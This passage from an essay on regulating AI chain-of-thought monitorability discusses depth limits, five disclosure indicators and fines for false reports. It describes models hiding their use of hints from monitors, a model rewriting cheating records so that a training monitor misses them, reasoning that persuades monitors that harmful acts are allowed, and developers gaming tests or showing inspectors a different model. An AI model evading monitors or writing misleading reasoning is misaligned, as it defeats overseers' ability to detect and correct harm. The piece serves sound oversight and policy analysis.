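The result also depends on the rules for counting. The software gives 5,728 for the ordinary model, 28% more than the count by hand, because it misses some shortcuts. Under a limit of 5,000, the same model would pass or fail depending on the method, so a regulation would have to specify the method.

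A developer would gain even more by disputing which parts of a system count as readable. If a model reasons through 1,000 latent states and its developer persuades the regulator that a translation tool makes each one readable, the official depth falls to that of a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the supposedly readable part alone. An inspector could also reword that part without changing its meaning. If the model's performance then dropped, that would suggest the model relied on something people can't read, though rewording can also lower performance for unrelated reasons.

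Memory that a model keeps between tasks creates another loophole. If the memory stores internal states instead of text, the model can continue an unreadable computation from one task to the next, with no fixed limit on its depth. An inspector who examined only a single task would miss this.

Depth is also a poor measure of how much a model can do with each step, which no-CoT capability measures more directly. The software calculated a depth of 4,096 for a simple 91-billion-parameter design that uses only part of its network for each token, and 11,268 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, so the larger model would pass a depth test more easily.

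Experiments on looped models suggest that a sharp rise in depth would justify closer inspection but wouldn't prove that a model's CoT is misleading. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, gave small looped models questions with the correct answer offered as the user's guess, told them to conceal that they had used it, and checked whether a monitor could still tell. When they increased the loops in a 1.4-billion-parameter model from four to eight, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. On five of the eight tasks, however, extra loops made little consistent difference. They also found no evidence that looped models were generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, though the two kinds of model also differed in training.

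### Five things a developer could report

Davies and Bearman take a broader approach, arguing that chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the model needs to write out its reasoning, people can read that reasoning, it reflects the model's computation, the monitor catches harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning provides information that the model's actions alone don't. They considered 21 possible disclosures, chose an indicator for each condition, and scored each disclosure from 1 to 5 for how easily an outsider could verify it.

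| Indicator | What it could catch | A way to game it | What an inspector needs | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to CoTs and architecture | A move from text to latent reasoning | Show inspectors a different model | Original CoTs and design details | 5 for CoTs, 3 for architecture |
| Naturalness | Drift away from readable language | Train for fluent text that omits the real reasons | CoTs that the inspector selects | 4 |
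| Faithfulness | Invented reasons and hidden codes | Train the model to mention the hints used in tests | The ability to alter prompts and CoTs and rerun the model | 4 |
| Detection | Harmful acts that the monitor misses | Test only familiar or obvious misconduct | The monitor in actual use and unseen test cases | 3 |
| Uplift | CoTs that add nothing useful | Compare with a weak monitor of actions | Both monitors and the same test cases | 2 |

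Uplift is the easiest of the five indicators to inflate and the hardest for an outsider to check. Suppose a monitor catches 50% of misconduct from actions alone and 80% when it can also read the CoT, an uplift of 30 percentage points. If the developer runs the actions-only test with a worse monitor that catches 30%, the uplift rises to 50 points, although the CoTs haven't changed. Davies and Bearman audited public disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. They rated all three companies as reporting uplift fully and the other four indicators partially.

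An explanation for show can also mislead a monitor. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's review of recent security incidents as evidence that a model's CoT can convince a monitor that a harmful activity is allowed. They recommend that companies include biased reasoning of this kind when they test uplift. Courts should want the same test, because a monitor that accepts an agent's excuses would provide poor evidence of what the agent knew.

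Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests to developers, partly so that nobody can train for a particular benchmark. They also expect the indicators to expose some gaming, because excellent faithfulness scores would look suspicious if the model's monitor missed most misconduct. Letting developers choose the tests suits voluntary reporting, but it would be a weak basis for fines, because each company could pick tests that its model passes. OpenAI has published many of its tests and the code to run them, which could give regulators a common starting point, though some of the tests depend on private or restricted data. Published tests can also end up in training data, so a regulator could use them to compare companies and keep a separate set secret for enforcement.

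Secrecy would matter most if developers could retake a test. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating so that the company's training monitor would be less likely to notice the cheating. With one attempt per record, none of the cheating fell below the level that Anthropic treats as severe. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% did. A regulator that sent developers detailed comments after every failure and allowed unlimited retries would give them the same advantage.

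The list leaves out the most informative disclosure, whether a developer puts training pressure on the CoT. Davies and Bearman call this pressure the best-documented cause of concealed reasoning. They rate the disclosure 5 out of 5 for informativeness but only 1 for verifiability, because outsiders can't see a company's training. An inspector inside the company could see it, and the tests with sampled or altered CoTs would show whether the reward depends on the CoT. Access on this scale has some precedent. METR has examined companies' internal models and their original CoTs under agreed terms, and Anthropic says it would generally try to share relevant details of its architectures with outside evaluators, though it worries about leaks.

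### Inspecting models that nobody sells yet

Most reports describe models already released. Redwood Research proposes that they cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Companies would report the spread of opaque serial depth across these models, and outside evaluators would confirm it. To protect trade secrets, a company could give each depth as a multiple of an open model's. For example, it could list the looped design in the table as "about four times the smallest Gemma 3 model", which would reveal little else about the design.

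Companies would also publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky and what evidence would change their minds. About every six months, outside experts would review each company's evidence on monitorability and run their own experiments. In the suggested stress tests, a model gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and evaluators see whether it can finish the harmful one without a monitor noticing. They would first simply instruct the model to do this, then train it to do it better, in case it was deliberately doing badly on the test. These tests would catch a model that writes honestly in normal use but could easily stop doing so, which the five indicators could miss.

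An inspector needs much less access to confirm a depth figure than to run the stress tests, because staff interviews and a whistleblowing channel might be enough to confirm the figure. A company could weaken both sources by letting only a few loyal employees know the whole design. For the stress tests, the inspector needs access to the model itself, permission to train it, and some assurance that it is the model the company has deployed, since Ansari includes lying about this among the threats that a regulator must plan for.

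Depth figures would also leave out some of the messages agents exchange. Redwood Research notes that agents could share parts of their caches while adding very little depth. It therefore asks companies to describe separately how their agents communicate and whether shared memories contain anything other than text.

### Fining low scores or false reports

A fine for a low monitorability score puts direct pressure on design, but it also gives developers a reason to train models specifically for the test. It falls hardest on developers that publish honest results, as OpenAI did with Astra.

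To enforce a fine for false reporting, the regulator compares a company's reports with its records, so nobody has to agree on how monitorable a model ought to be. The rule could also penalize specific acts of concealment, such as secretly training a model on its monitor's verdicts or giving inspectors a different model from the one on sale.

California's SB 53 already forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the provider's other duties.

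The accident with GPT-5.4 Thinking shows why the law should distinguish mistakes from lies. OpenAI did not keep its commitment to leave CoTs alone during part of that model's training, but there is no sign that the company knew this when it repeated the commitment. It found the problem by building a system that scans past training runs for exposed CoTs. If every inaccurate statement led to the same fine, a developer would be safer without such a system. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but this protection doesn't cover deliberate violations. An AI regulator could likewise spare a developer that reports an accidental exposure within 30 days and heavily fine one that hides it.

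But a developer can satisfy a rule against false reporting by truthfully stating that nobody can read its model, and keep selling it. Low scores therefore need consequences of their own. Restrictions on use would probably do less damage than fines, because a regulator can fit them to the risk. For example, it could bar a low-scoring agent from using passwords or installing firmware without a person's approval. The developer would lose sales where unreadable reasoning is most dangerous, but could still sell the agent for work that customers can easily check. The developer would still want to inflate the score, so the regulator would have to choose the tests and keep some secret.

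The hardest case is a model that has learned to write reassuring CoTs without its developer's knowledge. The developer then reports in good faith, and all the records it hands over support the report. A penalty for lying wouldn't apply, but one for negligence might, if a known and practical check would have revealed the problem. A company that skipped two person-weeks of work on keeping CoTs out of its reward code would struggle to convince a court that its assurances were reasonable.
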